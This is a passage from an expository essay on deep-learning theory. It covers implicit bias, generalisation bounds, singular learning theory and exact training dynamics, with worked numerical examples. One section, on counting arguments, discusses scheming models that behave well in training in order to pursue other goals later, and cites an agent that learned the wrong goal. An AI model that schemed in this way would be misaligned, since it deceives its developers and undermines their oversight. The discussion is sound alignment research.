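*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the result to homogeneous networks. In these networks, multiplying all the parameters by c multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L. A plain ReLU network without biases is homogeneous, and L is its number of layers. For example, doubling every weight of the two-arm network makes its output four times as large.

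Scaling up the weights of such a network scales up all its scores without changing any classification. Lyu and Li therefore studied the normalised margin, which is the smallest score on the correct side divided by the L-th power of the length of the parameter vector. Once the training loss is low enough for the network to classify every training example correctly, a smoothed version of this margin never decreases. The direction of the parameters approaches a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point of the problem of finding the shortest parameter vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

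A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for a solution, much as a point with zero gradient does in an ordinary minimisation problem. It need not be the best solution, or even the best one in its neighbourhood. A network may have many KKT points, and the theorem does not determine which one a training run approaches, so the training path may still decide which function the network learns, even in the limit. The theorem also concerns the length of the parameter vector, and Vardi notes that it is often hard to work out what a short vector implies about the function.

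The theorem also requires a loss with an exponential tail, such as the logistic loss. Its proof covers ReLU networks only when the training steps are infinitely small, because the proof for steps of ordinary size requires a smoothness that ReLU networks lack. The theorem does not cover networks with biases in their later layers or residual networks, in which some connections skip layers, because these networks are not homogeneous. Vardi wrote in 2022 that researchers did not understand the implicit bias of such networks well.

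Lyu and Li's experiments suggest that ordinary training ends far from the limit. They trained convolutional networks on MNIST for 10,000 passes. The normalised margin reached about 0.00018 with a constant learning rate and about 0.0012 when they raised the learning rate as the loss fell.

### Limits on a general rule

In all these results, training reaches, or at least tends towards, the perfect solution that minimises some measure of size. Two negative results show that this kind of rule fails even in very small cases, although researchers had hoped it would cover deep networks in general, perhaps with a different measure for each architecture.

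In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, Razin and Cohen (2020) considered a two-by-two table. The top right and bottom left entries are 1, the bottom right entry is 0, and the model has to fill in the top left entry. The model is a product of two or more tables of weights, which amounts to a linear network. Gunasekar and colleagues had conjectured in 2017 that gradient descent from very small initial weights finds the completed table with the smallest nuclear norm, a common measure of a table's size. If so, the model would fill in 0.

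Razin and Cohen proved that the missing entry can instead grow without limit. Their argument uses the determinant, which is top left × bottom right minus top right × bottom left. If the determinant of the model's table is positive at the start, it stays positive throughout training. A positive determinant means that top left × bottom right is greater than top right × bottom left, which approaches 1 as the model learns the three known entries. Bottom right approaches 0, so top left must grow without limit. When bottom right is 0.01, for example, top left must be about 100 or more. Every norm of the table therefore goes to infinity as the loss goes to zero.

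The proof assumes infinitely small steps and layers of matching size at the start, which is an idealisation of small random weights. It covers only starts with a positive determinant, about half of those drawn from the usual random distributions. Under those assumptions, it rules out every norm as a general rule for this kind of model. If the known 0 is replaced by a small number such as 0.01, the proof no longer shows that the missing entry goes to infinity, but training can still end far from the smallest norm.

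Razin and Cohen think that rank may be a better guide than size. A table has rank 1 when its rows are multiples of one another, and as the missing entry grows, the table approaches rank 1. In their experiments, gradient descent also favoured low rank in a related class of nonlinear models, but it does not seem to do so everywhere. According to Vardi, *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks* (2022) showed that two-layer ReLU networks trained with the squared loss on small datasets are not biased towards low-rank weight tables.

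Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, ruled out a much wider class of rules for a much smaller network. They trained a single neuron, ReLU(w·x), with infinitely small steps from w = 0. They asked whether there is a function R(w) such that, for any data, training ends at a w with the smallest R among those that fit the data perfectly. They proved that for three or more inputs the only such functions are constant, except possibly at w = 0, so minimizing R does not favor any nonzero solution over another.

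Their proof starts from three training examples. The input (3, −1, 0) has the target 16, (4, 2, 0) has the target 18, and (0, γ, γ) has the target 0, where γ can vary. Any w = (5, −1, s) with s ≤ 0 fits all three, whatever γ is. Training ends at s = 0 for γ = 0, at about −0.04 for γ = 1, and at about −0.21 for γ = 5. Early in training, the third example has a positive score, so training lowers the third weight. Once the score turns negative, the ReLU outputs the correct 0 and the third weight stops changing. A larger γ lowers the weight further before that happens.

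A rule R would have to rate all these endpoints as equally good, since each is the outcome of some training run that could have ended at any of the others. Rotating and rescaling the data extends the same argument to every other w. Vardi and Shamir also considered a network with one hidden ReLU neuron and concluded that R could express only a tendency for the two layers to have weights of equal size. This conclusion rests on an assumption that they supported with experiments but did not prove.

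An approximate rule still holds, because the neuron's weights never move further from any perfect solution during training. If they start at zero, they therefore end at most twice as long as the shortest perfect solution. In the example, the learned weights (5, −1, −0.21) are less than 0.1% longer than the shortest solution, (5, −1, 0). Vardi and Shamir also left open the possibility of an exact rule that depends on the data in some simple way.

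The negative results therefore exclude one way of summarising what training does, but they do not show that the outcome is unknowable, since the proofs depend on knowing it. Vardi and Shamir wrote an equation for the neuron's whole path for each γ, and Razin and Cohen proved where the missing entry was heading. When Vardi surveyed the field in 2022, nobody had an exact summary or an equation for the path of large nonlinear networks. He wrote that for the squared loss researchers did not understand "even extremely simple models".

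### The order of the examples

Søgaard's argument about training concerns a different part of the path, the order of the training examples. He argues that sensitivity to this order is enough to make even a network with two parameters training-opaque. Thousands or millions of examples may have affected each parameter, and usually nobody has recorded their order.

One of his examples is the perceptron, an early linear classifier that changes its weights only when it misclassifies a point. Suppose its weights start at zero and it trains on the four points from Soudry and colleagues. If (0.5, 1.5) comes first, the perceptron adds that point to its weights, classifies all four points correctly and stays at (0.5, 1.5). If (1.5, 0.5) comes first, it stays at (1.5, 0.5) instead. The first classifier gives the new point (2, −1) a score of −0.5 and the second gives it 2.5, so they assign it opposite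 labels.

Søgaard makes an exception for methods that are guaranteed to converge to the same result. For example, ID5R builds a decision tree one example at a time and produces the same tree whatever order the examples come in. Logistic regression on separable data is another exception, at least in the limit. Soudry and colleagues saw much the same long-run behaviour when they used random batches, and later work proved that the limit is the same. But convergence can be as slow as 1/log t, so the guarantee may not help much with a classifier trained for an hour.

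Other parts of the training path matter besides the order of the examples. The two-weight model has only one training example, so there is no order to vary, but the function it learns still depends on the starting values.

Søgaard also argues that the order of training has no bearing on inference-opacity. The random draw that sets a network's starting weights could produce exactly the weights that another network reaches only after a long training run. This is extremely unlikely but possible, because computers store each weight with a limited number of digits. The two networks would perform the same steps on every input, so an expert would find them equally hard to follow. The training history therefore cannot be what makes a network inference-opaque.

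This seems right, but the history can still be useful evidence. Someone who knows that a model started training with tiny weights can guess that it relies on few inputs, then check the guess against the final weights. The guess would be just as true of the lucky copy, but nobody would have had a reason to make it. We can also use the history to explain why the two-weight model ignores x₁, which we can't do by inspecting the weights alone. The model ignores x₁ because u₂ grew faster than u₁. That explanation is false of a copy that came about by chance, even though the copy ignores x₁ too.

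### A complete record of the path

Builders could remove part of this ignorance by saving every weight, activation and gradient during training, which Simon and colleagues point out is possible. But Søgaard estimates that a summary of the training history of a network with n parameters, trained on m batches, would have to cover at least m × n² interactions, or 10¹⁸ with a million of each. He compares the task to explaining how somebody became who they are.

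Someone who could absorb such a record still might not know what the network computes. The record ends with the final weights, which completely determine the function. In the two-weight model, those weights are easy to read, and they are enough to find the output for (1, 0) without the earlier entries. In a network with a billion parameters, the final weights are a billion numbers, so the problem of size remains. The earlier entries explain how the weights came about, which is what we don't understand about a training-opaque network.

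A record also covers only one run. The log of a run with α = 10 ends at β = (0.4, 0.8) and doesn't show that α = 0.01 would have led to a β near (0, 1). The formula that Woodworth and colleagues derived gives both endpoints without any training.

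## The reply from generalisation theory

Generalisation theory studies how often a network will be wrong on new examples, a question we can ask without following its training path or reading its weights. Wilson's ICML paper *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that decades-old parts of the theory explain why overparameterised networks can do well on new data. Most of the paper's examples are not neural networks.

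### A large polynomial that can fit noise

One of them is a polynomial, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + …, with terms up to x¹⁵⁰. It has 151 coefficients and can pass through any labels on 151 distinct points, so it can fit pure noise. Wilson adds a penalty to the loss:

loss = misfit to the data + Σ γʲwⱼ²

Here wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ, and γ is a number above 1, so higher powers are penalised more heavily. The fitted polynomial includes them only when the lower powers cannot fit the data.

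In the three-point example, the labels are 1, 0 and 1 at x = −1, 0 and 1. Suppose misfit is penalised so heavily that the curve has to pass through all three points. With γ = 10, the curve with the smallest penalty is 0.99x² + 0.0099x⁴ + …, which is very nearly the parabola x². Its value at x = 0.5 is 0.248. With γ = 1, every power is penalised equally, and the curve with the smallest penalty gives equal weight to all 75 even powers from x² to x¹⁵⁰. Its value is 0.004 at x = 0.5 and more than 10⁶⁹ at x = −3. Both curves have 151 coefficients and no training error.

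Wilson calls a preference of this kind a soft inductive bias. A hard bias would rule out the high powers altogether, even if the data required them. He compared three polynomials on three problems, using training sets of different sizes: one of order 2, one of order 15, and one of order 15 with the penalty. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as the others every time. A well-known textbook result is that a polynomial of middling order is best. Wilson attributes this to a penalty that treats all powers alike, as with γ = 1.

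His other main example is a Gaussian process, which predicts a new label from the labels of similar training examples and can amount to a sum of infinitely many fixed functions. Wilson fitted one to CIFAR-10 with some of the labels altered, as in the random-label experiment. It made no training errors and still did reasonably well on new pictures, though it did steadily worse on them as he altered more labels. The marginal likelihood, which is the probability that the model would produce the training labels before it is fitted to any data, also fell.

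Deep networks are therefore not the only models that can fit noise and still generalise. The comparison with the polynomial is less helpful in explaining why networks can do this. The polynomial was given an explicit penalty, but nobody writes one for a network, so its preference for some solutions over others has to come from its architecture and training. Wilson acknowledges this difference and says that researchers are at an early stage of understanding how size and other factors shape that preference.

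### Double descent

As researchers enlarge a model, its test error often falls, climbs to a peak near the size at which the model can just fit the training data, and then falls again. This pattern is called double descent. If extra parameters only helped a model fit noise, test error should keep rising beyond that size. Belkin and colleagues brought double descent to wide attention in 2019, but Wilson traces it back to at least 1989. It also appears in linear models and random forests.

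One of his demonstrations is a linear model whose inputs are noisy copies of the answer. The smallest version has one training example with a target of 1, and each input equals the target plus random noise of about the same size. If there is only one input and its value is 0.1, the only perfect fit gives it a weight of 10, which multiplies the noise in every later prediction by ten. With 100 inputs, there are infinitely many perfect fits. The one with the smallest weights gives each input a weight of about 0.005 on average, and the noise largely cancels. For a new example with a target of 1, it predicts about 0.5, give or take 0.1. That is too low, but far more reliable than the single-input model's prediction, even though this model has a hundred times as many parameters.

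Wilson explains the second descent through effective dimensionality, which counts the directions in parameter space that the data have pinned down. If the loss has curvature cᵢ in direction i, the effective dimensionality is

Σ cᵢ/(cᵢ + s)

where s is a threshold that the researcher chooses. A direction adds nearly 1 if its curvature is far above s and nearly 0 if it is far below. Take a model with 1,000 parameters, two directions of curvature 100 and 998 of curvature 0.0001. With s = 1, its effective dimensionality is about 2.1. The misfit term of the 151-coefficient polynomial, with three training points, has at most three directions of nonzero curvature.

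In a ResNet-18, a standard image network, effective dimensionality rose with the width of the layers until the network could fit its training images, then fell along with test error. Wilson attributes this to flat solutions, which have few sharply curved directions. As models get larger, these solutions take up a growing share of the parameter settings that fit the data, so training is more likely to reach one. He calls it an open question why larger models are so strongly biased towards simple solutions.

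### A guarantee from the size of a file

Wilson's formal argument uses a theorem called the countable-hypothesis bound:

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ·√[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n]

The hypothesis h is one possible learned function. R(h) is its average loss on new examples from the same source as the training data, and R̂(h) is its average loss on the n training examples. Δ is the range of the loss, which is 1 if a wrong answer scores 1 and a right one scores 0. P(h) is a weight we assign to h before seeing the data, and the weights of all possible functions add up to at most 1. The bound fails with probability at most δ, which is often 0.05. The logarithms are natural.

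The proof starts with a single function h, chosen before anyone has seen the data. The probability that its training loss falls more than g below its expected loss is at most e^(−2ng²/Δ²). The proof then divides the permitted failure probability δ among all the functions, giving each a share of δ·P(h). Setting the two expressions equal and solving for g gives the square root in the bound. Because the shares add up to no more than δ, the bound holds for all the functions at once, including whichever one training finds. The proof doesn't depend on the training path or the number of functions the architecture can express.

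Functions with a large P(h) get a tight bound, so the choice of P matters. A popular choice halves P(h) for every extra bit in the shortest program that computes h, whose length is the Kolmogorov complexity of h. No general method can compute this length, but the size of any file that reproduces the network gives an upper limit. If the file has C bits, log 1/P(h) is at most C·log 2 + 2·log C.

Suppose there are 50,000 training examples, as in CIFAR-10, and ignore the small terms. A network that compresses to 1,000 bits has a gap between training error and true error of at most

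√(1,000 × 0.693 / 100,000) ≈ 0.08

so if it makes 5% errors in training, it makes at most about 13% on new data. For a network with 10 million parameters stored uncompressed at 32 bits each, the same sum gives √(320,000,000 × 0.693 / 100,000), or about 47. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so that bound is useless, or "vacuous" in the jargon. With 50,000 examples, the file has to be smaller than about 18 kilobytes for the gap to come out below 1.

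The bound also distinguishes networks trained on real labels from those trained on random ones. Writing down 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, or 21 kilobytes, and hardly any set of random labels has a shorter description. A network that has memorised them therefore cannot be compressed far enough to give a useful bound. Zhang and colleagues had asked for a measure of complexity that could make this distinction, and Wilson rightly points out that this one does.

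PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the idea from one function to a distribution of good ones. Specifying a region of good parameter settings takes fewer bits than specifying one setting exactly, so the bound is tighter.

### How tight the bounds are

To get files this small, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, did not train every parameter freely. They set

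θ = θ₀ + Pw

where θ₀ is the random starting point, P is a fixed random table and w is a much shorter list of numbers. Training changes only w. Anyone with the random seed can regenerate θ₀ and P, so the file needs to contain only w, which they rounded to a few distinct values and compressed. Their best network for MNIST took up 0.38 kilobytes.

Wilson cites Lotfi and colleagues' bound of 16.6% error on CIFAR-10, which holds with at least 95% probability, as surprisingly tight. But they first trained the network on part of the data, then counted only the bits needed to describe how training on the rest changed it. When they counted the bits needed to describe all the changes from the random start, the bound was 58.2%.

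| Dataset | Error from guessing | Bound, counting all the learning | Bound, after training on part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| FashionMNIST (pictures of clothes) | 90% | 32.8% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds in the last column are "no explanation for generalization at all". The networks hardly changed in the second stage, so those bounds amount to testing a trained network on data it has not seen. Only the 58.2% bound bears on Wilson's argument. It is far above the error rates of good networks, but it guarantees that the compressed network has learned something about pictures in general.

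The bounds also depend on structure in the data. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the labels, every bound went to 100%. When they shuffled the pixels, convolutional networks, which detect local patterns, lost their advantage over plain layered ones. Training with random batches or with the whole dataset at every step made little difference to the bounds, which were 74.7% and 75.3% respectively for one network on CIFAR-10.

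Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, doubt that the bound's tightness explains much. Real networks make almost no training errors, but the compressed networks make many, and their training error grows with the training set until it is close to their test error. The complexity term hardly changes as the data increase. So Zhang and Louis think the bound measures the quality of the compression more than it explains why the original network generalises. They have a similar complaint about measures based on the size of the weights. Changing the optimiser reduced one such measure from around 100,000 to around 0.1, while test error barely changed.

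The bounds are still valid, but they apply to the compressed network. Extending them to the original requires a further argument that the two networks behave alike, which Lotfi and colleagues list as an open problem. They also found that their bounds gave better guarantees for smaller networks, although larger ones usually perform better.

### Bounds for language models

Language models predict the next token, a word or part of a word. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first useful bounds for them. It treated each document as one training example, which left so few examples that the bounds were useful only for drastically compressed models, and those models wrote ungrammatical text.

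Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, treated each token as a data point instead. Their dataset had 1.2 trillion tokens, and with that many data points, even a model file of many gigabytes can give a useful bound. They used published versions of Meta's LLaMA2 models with each weight rounded to about two bits. For the version with 7 billion parameters, they could guarantee that its top guess for the next token is wrong at most 47.5% of the time. For the version with 70 billion, the bound was 58.3% because its file was so much bigger, even though its training loss was lower.

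Because tokens within a document depend on one another, the guarantee covers only contexts that occur in the dataset, with the next token drawn afresh, and not new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues reply that the next token is often hard to predict, especially at the start of a sentence, so a model could not do well by memorising. An estimate of the quantity that the guarantee bounds also tracked the scores of GPT-2 models on other language tasks very closely.

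By 2025 theorists could prove generalisation bounds that improve as models grow. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) covers models trained to reach the lowest loss for a given amount of computing, which takes about 20 training tokens per parameter. As these models grow, the number of bits needed to store the weights stays roughly constant per training token, while the loss becomes less variable and rounding the weights does less harm. In a typical case, the bound on the gap between training loss and expected loss on new text is about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). For comparison, the training loss is about 2 nats, and guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 11.

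They also estimated how much information a model contains without compressing its weights. Their method uses an imagined sender and receiver who start with identical untrained models. The sender transmits the training text one token at a time, using the model's current predictions to shorten the message, and both then train their models on that token. At the end the receiver has both the text and the trained model. The estimate of the information in the model is the total length of the transmission minus the length needed to send the text alone using the finished model. In the Pythia family of models, this estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters, so a model with a hundred times the parameters would hold only about ten times the information.

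*Requential Coding* (2026) turns this kind of estimate into a guarantee. With the data fixed at 2 billion tokens, its bounds improve as models get larger, as does the actual test loss. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends the approach to a later stage of training, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check. The file there describes only the change from the earlier model, so the bound, like the 16.6% one, does not explain what the model learned before that stage.

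The bounds have improved rapidly, which has removed an old objection that they get worse for better models. Finzi and colleagues say, however, that their argument gives evidence that a model's complexity is low but "falls short of explaining why".

### A better count than the number of parameters

Effective dimensionality improves on counting parameters but has the defect of depending on how a network encodes its function. In the two-weight model, settings that computed the same function had very different curvatures. Singular learning theory offers a measure without this defect, the local learning coefficient.

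Hoogland (2025), in the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, describes the learning coefficient, λ, in terms of volume. As ε shrinks, the volume of parameter space around a solution with a loss within ε of the solution's own shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. A small λ means that many nearby parameter settings are almost as good.

Consider the model f(x) = abx, with two parameters a and b, when the true function is zero. If the inputs have an average square of 1, the mean squared loss is a²b². It is zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the perfect solutions form a cross instead of a single point. Within the square where a and b both lie between −1 and 1, the share of settings with a loss below ε is

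√ε·(1 + ½·log 1/ε)

The logarithm changes too slowly to affect the power, so λ = 1/2. For comparison, two ordinary parameters with one best setting have a loss like a² + b². The settings with a loss below ε fill a circle of area πε, so λ = 1. In general, p ordinary parameters give λ = p/2.

With ε = 0.0001, about 5.6% of the square is good enough for the product model, compared with about 0.008% for the ordinary one. Cutting ε by another factor of 100 shrinks the product model's share about sevenfold and the ordinary model's a hundredfold.

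Effective dimensionality goes wrong here because it gives two different counts for the same function. The network computes the zero function both at a = 1, b = 0 and at a = b = 0. At the first point the loss curves in one direction, so the count is about 1. At the second the loss curves in no direction, so the count is 0. By contrast, λ is 1/2 at both points.

The coefficient matters because of what it does to a Bayesian learner, one that starts with a spread of probability over all parameter settings and updates it on the data. Such a learner concentrates on the region with the lowest value of

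nL + λ·log n

where n is the number of examples and L is the lowest loss in the region. Say a narrow region has L = 0.10 and λ = 5, and a broad one has L = 0.11 and λ = 1. With a few hundred examples the broad region wins. The narrow one takes over at about 3,200 examples, when the difference in loss, 0.01n, outgrows the difference in complexity, 4·log n. The learner's expected excess loss on new data is about λ/n, so a network with a billion parameters need not overfit if its λ is small.

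Hoogland acknowledges that actual training is not Bayesian. He takes predictions from the idealised learner and tests them on networks trained in the usual way. The two-weight model is a reason for caution, because its runs ended at different functions depending on where they started, and a calculation of volumes that ignores the starting point would miss this.

### Training as a search for short programs

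If compressible functions generalise, and networks generalise, perhaps training is in effect a search for short programs that account for the data. Some researchers in interpretability and at the leading AI companies hold a version of this view. Its ideal form is Solomonoff induction, which dates from the 1960s. It considers every possible program, gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and keeps those that agree with the data. No computer can carry this out, but the hypothesis is that gradient descent on a large network does something roughly similar with a feasible amount of computation.

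A favourite example is a small network trained to add numbers modulo 113 (where 100 + 20 gives 7). Given 30% of the possible sums, it first memorised them and failed on the rest, but much later in training it began to get the rest right too. Memorising the training sums takes about 26,000 bits, while the rule can be written in one line of code, and both fit the training data perfectly. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues found a related difference when they trained GPT-2 models on sequences of numbers. As they rounded the weights more coarsely, the models lost their recall of random sequences much sooner than their recall of sequences generated by a short program.

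These cases show that networks can learn short rules, and that such rules survive compression better than memorised lists. They don't show that training generally leads to short rules, or how it would. The useful bounds for language models allow files of many gigabytes, which are short only compared with the training data. Lillicrap and Kording would expect this, since a model has to store its facts about balloons and clowns somewhere.

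Even if true, the hypothesis would not make networks easy to follow, because even a short program, like the one that searches every continuation in Go, can be impossible to trace. Kolmogorov complexity also depends only on the learned function, not on how a network computes it. The two-arm and bent-line networks compute the same function, so they have exactly the same complexity despite their different mechanisms.

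### What a bound on average error leaves open

Even if the 16.6% bound for CIFAR-10 held without qualification, a builder would still have to run the network to find out what it does with a particular picture. The standard test set has 10,000 pictures in ten classes. There are more than 10³⁵⁰⁰ ways of labelling them with at most 16.6% errors, and the bound does not favour any of these over the others.

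A low average error can hide failures on rare inputs. If one input in a thousand has some unusual property and the network is wrong about all of them, its error rate rises by only 0.001, which a guarantee with a gap of 0.08 would not reveal. The guarantee also doesn't cover new kinds of input, because it assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training data. The two-arm network and the network that goes flat below −1 have similar lengths and agree on every input from −1 to 1, so a bound based on such inputs is nearly the same for both. At x = −3, however, they give 3 and 1. Wilson's polynomial gives about 9.8 there, because a preference for low powers differs from a preference for straight lines.

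The blog essay *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?* objects more generally that a bound cannot be a scientific explanation, because it is a theorem and no experiment could refute it. That seems too strong. The theorem applies to networks only because those trained on real data turn out to be compressible, which is an empirical finding that could have been false. But this compressibility is also what most needs explaining, and the theorem assumes it.

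Wilson acknowledges that deep networks are "in many ways" not well understood, and says that representation learning is mainly what sets them apart. A Gaussian process usually uses a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, whereas a network learns one. For example, a network can learn to treat photographs of different faces turned to the same angle as similar, and then predict an angle unlike any in its training data. The bounds do not account for this success on unfamiliar inputs.

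He also thinks that respectable generalisation doesn't require the biases of the optimiser, because most parameter settings that fit the data do well. He cites experiments in which researchers sampled parameters at random instead of training. This is compatible with the view that the training path decides the learned function, since two runs can have the same error rate and still produce different outputs for thousands of inputs. Builders can therefore ignore the path if they care only about the error rate, but not if they need to know which function the network learned.

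### The dispute over counting arguments

The difference matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. One worry is that a model could be a schemer, which behaves well in training so that it can later pursue other goals. Joe Carlsmith's report on schemers discusses a counting argument that a well-behaved model is more likely to be a schemer, because many goals would give a model a reason to behave well in training and only a few of them are the intended ones. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* describes the general pattern: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

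In February 2024 Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They pointed out that the same argument would prove that deep learning does not work, because nearly all the functions that fit a training set fail on new data. Fewer than one in 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures has an error rate as low as 16.6%, yet trained networks routinely do better. The counting argument requires every possibility to be equally likely, but training favours some over others. Belrose and Pope also doubted that a model has the inner goals, separate from its behaviour, that the argument counts.

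Some who replied agreed that a plain count is weak evidence, for the reason Belrose and Pope gave. Others objected to the comparison with overfitting. One argued that researchers spent years finding architectures and training methods that generalise, so the success of today's networks does not show that expecting overfitting beforehand was wrong. Nobody has yet done comparable work to prevent scheming, and there may be less room for failed attempts.

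The bounds explain why the comparison works for overfitting but not for scheming. An overfitted network has a high error rate on new data, and a network that compresses well and fits its training data cannot have one. But a schemer that answers every ordinary request correctly also has a low error rate. The theorem gives no evidence against such a network if it is compressible and the situations where it would misbehave are rare or absent from the data.

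Langosco and colleagues have already observed a milder failure of this kind. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training. Neither the number of possible goals nor the agent's score on the original kind of level would have predicted which goal it learned.

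Belrose and Pope are right, then, that the number of bad possibilities is poor evidence for scheming, but the good generalisation of deep networks is also poor evidence against it. We would need to know how likely training is to produce a schemer compared with an honest model that behaves the same way in training. That could depend on which model takes fewer bits to describe or fills more of the parameter space, and nobody has measured either for a large model. Hoogland also uses a deceptive model and an aligned one as his example of models that training behaviour cannot distinguish, and he thinks telling them apart requires looking at their internal structure.

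## The reply from theories of training dynamics

A generalisation bound holds for whatever function training finds, and applying it doesn't require knowing how training found that function. Theorists of training dynamics instead use the update rule to calculate the result of training. For a few idealised networks, they can write down the entire learned function without training the network. These results are the best mathematical case against the view that the training path makes networks opaque.

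### Linear networks with a hidden layer

Training a linear network such as W₂W₁x is a nonlinear problem because its two weight matrices multiply each other. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves the equations for this kind of training.

The smallest example has one input, one hidden unit and one output, so f(x) = b·a·x. Suppose the input has an average square of 1 and the right answer is σx. The loss is then ½(σ − ab)², and gradient descent with very small steps gives

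τ da/dt = b(σ − ab) and τ db/dt = a(σ − ab)

where τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. Let s = ab, the slope that the network has learned so far. By the product rule, τ ds/dt = (a² + b²)(σ − s). If a and b start equal, they stay equal, so a² + b² = 2s and

τ ds/dt = 2s(σ − s)

Learning is slow at first because s is small, then speeds up, then slows again as s approaches σ. The time it takes to get from s₀ to s is

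t = (τ/2σ)·log[s(σ − s₀) / (s₀(σ − s))]

For a larger network with many inputs and outputs, Saxe and colleagues split the relation between them into modes, each of which pairs a pattern of inputs with a pattern of outputs. The strength σ of a mode measures how strongly the two patterns are correlated in the training data. Under suitable conditions, each mode follows the equation above independently of the others. Starting from s = 0.01, the network half learns a mode of strength 4 in (τ/8)·log 399, or about 0.75τ, and a mode of strength 1 in (τ/2)·log 99, or about 2.3τ.

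| Time | Share learned, strength 4 | Share learned, strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5τ | 12% | 3% |
| 0.75τ | 50% | 4% |
| 1.3τ | 99% | 12% |
| 2.3τ | 100% | 50% |
| 4τ | 100% | 97% |

Stopping training at 1.3τ gives a function with nearly all of the strong mode and an eighth of the weak one. The weakest modes are often noise. According to the Simons Foundation's *How Do Deep Networks of AI Learn?*, this explains why networks overfit when trained for too long.

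The hidden layer causes the staggered timing. Without it, the network has a single weight w for each mode, which follows τ dw/dt = σ − w. Starting from zero, w reaches half its final value at 0.69τ, whatever the mode's strength σ. The two networks can express the same functions, but adding a hidden layer makes the dynamics "change dramatically" (*Make Haste Slowly*, 2025).

The derivation assumes tiny steps, inputs that are uncorrelated and equally variable, and starting weights that keep the modes from interfering with one another. To see how much these assumptions matter, Saxe and colleagues generated 32 items with 1,000 properties each, using a branching tree so that some items were more closely related than others. Linear networks that started from small random weights followed the predicted curves fairly well. A nonlinear network with tanh units did too, although Saxe and colleagues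 warn that this probably depends on the problem.

Only one linear function fits these data best, so we know without the equation that a network with a large enough hidden layer will end up computing it. The equation adds the order and timing of the changes during training. The theory also predicts the outcome when the hidden layer is too small. For example, a network that can represent only ten modes ends up with the ten strongest.

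### A formula for the learned function

The neural tangent kernel gives predictions for networks that keep their nonlinear functions. It measures how far a training step on one input changes the output on another. Let g(x) be the list of slopes of the output for x, one for each parameter. The kernel is

K(x, x′) = g(x)·g(x′)

which means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the products. If the output for x′ is too high by r, a small gradient step on x′ changes the parameters by −ηr·g(x′), and so changes the output for x by −ηr·K(x, x′).

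In most networks g changes during training, and K changes with it. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that K stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers. Its value no longer depends on the random draw of the starting weights, only on the network's depth, its activation function and the variance of the draw. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, showed that such a network trains exactly like its linearisation,

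f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + g(x)·(θ − θ₀)

which is linear in the parameters but usually not in the input.

Suppose the untrained network outputs 0 for every input. Each training step adds some multiple of g(x₁), g(x₂) and so on to the parameters, one term for each training input. By the end the parameters have therefore moved by c₁g(x₁) + c₂g(x₂) + …, for some numbers c. The output for a new input x is then c₁K(x, x₁) + c₂K(x, x₂) + …. Since the network must fit every training target, there is one equation for each c. Solving them all gives

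f(x) = K(x, X)·K(X, X)⁻¹·y

where X stands for all the training inputs and y for their targets.

Take two training points whose kernel values are 1 with themselves and 0.5 with each other, so that K(X, X) has the rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). The targets are 1 and 0. The equations are

c₁ + 0.5c₂ = 1 and 0.5c₁ + c₂ = 0

which give c₁ = 4/3 and c₂ = −2/3. If a new input has kernel values of 0.8 and 0.6 with the two training points, the trained network's output for it is 0.8 × 4/3 − 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.67. The same calculation works for any other input, so the whole learned function follows from the data and the architecture.

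The formula also shows what each training label contributed. For the new input, it simplifies to 0.67·y₁ + 0.27·y₂, so changing the second target from 0 to 1 would raise the output to 0.93. The order of the examples has no effect, because any sequence of small steps that ends in a perfect fit gives the same c₁ and c₂. Such a network is hardly training-opaque in Søgaard's sense, because experts can use two equations to work out how the data led to the parameters.

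Real networks rarely start with an output of zero. In general, the final output has an extra term,

f₀(x) − K(x, X)·K(X, X)⁻¹·f₀(X)

where f₀ is the function before training. Suppose the untrained network outputs 0.3 for the new input and 0.1 and −0.2 for the training points. The extra term is 0.3 − (0.67 × 0.1 − 0.27 × 0.2), or about 0.29, and the final output is 0.95 instead of 0.67. Two infinitely wide networks with different random starts can therefore learn different functions from the same data. But the outputs for any input follow a bell curve across random starts, and Lee and colleagues give formulas for its mean and spread.

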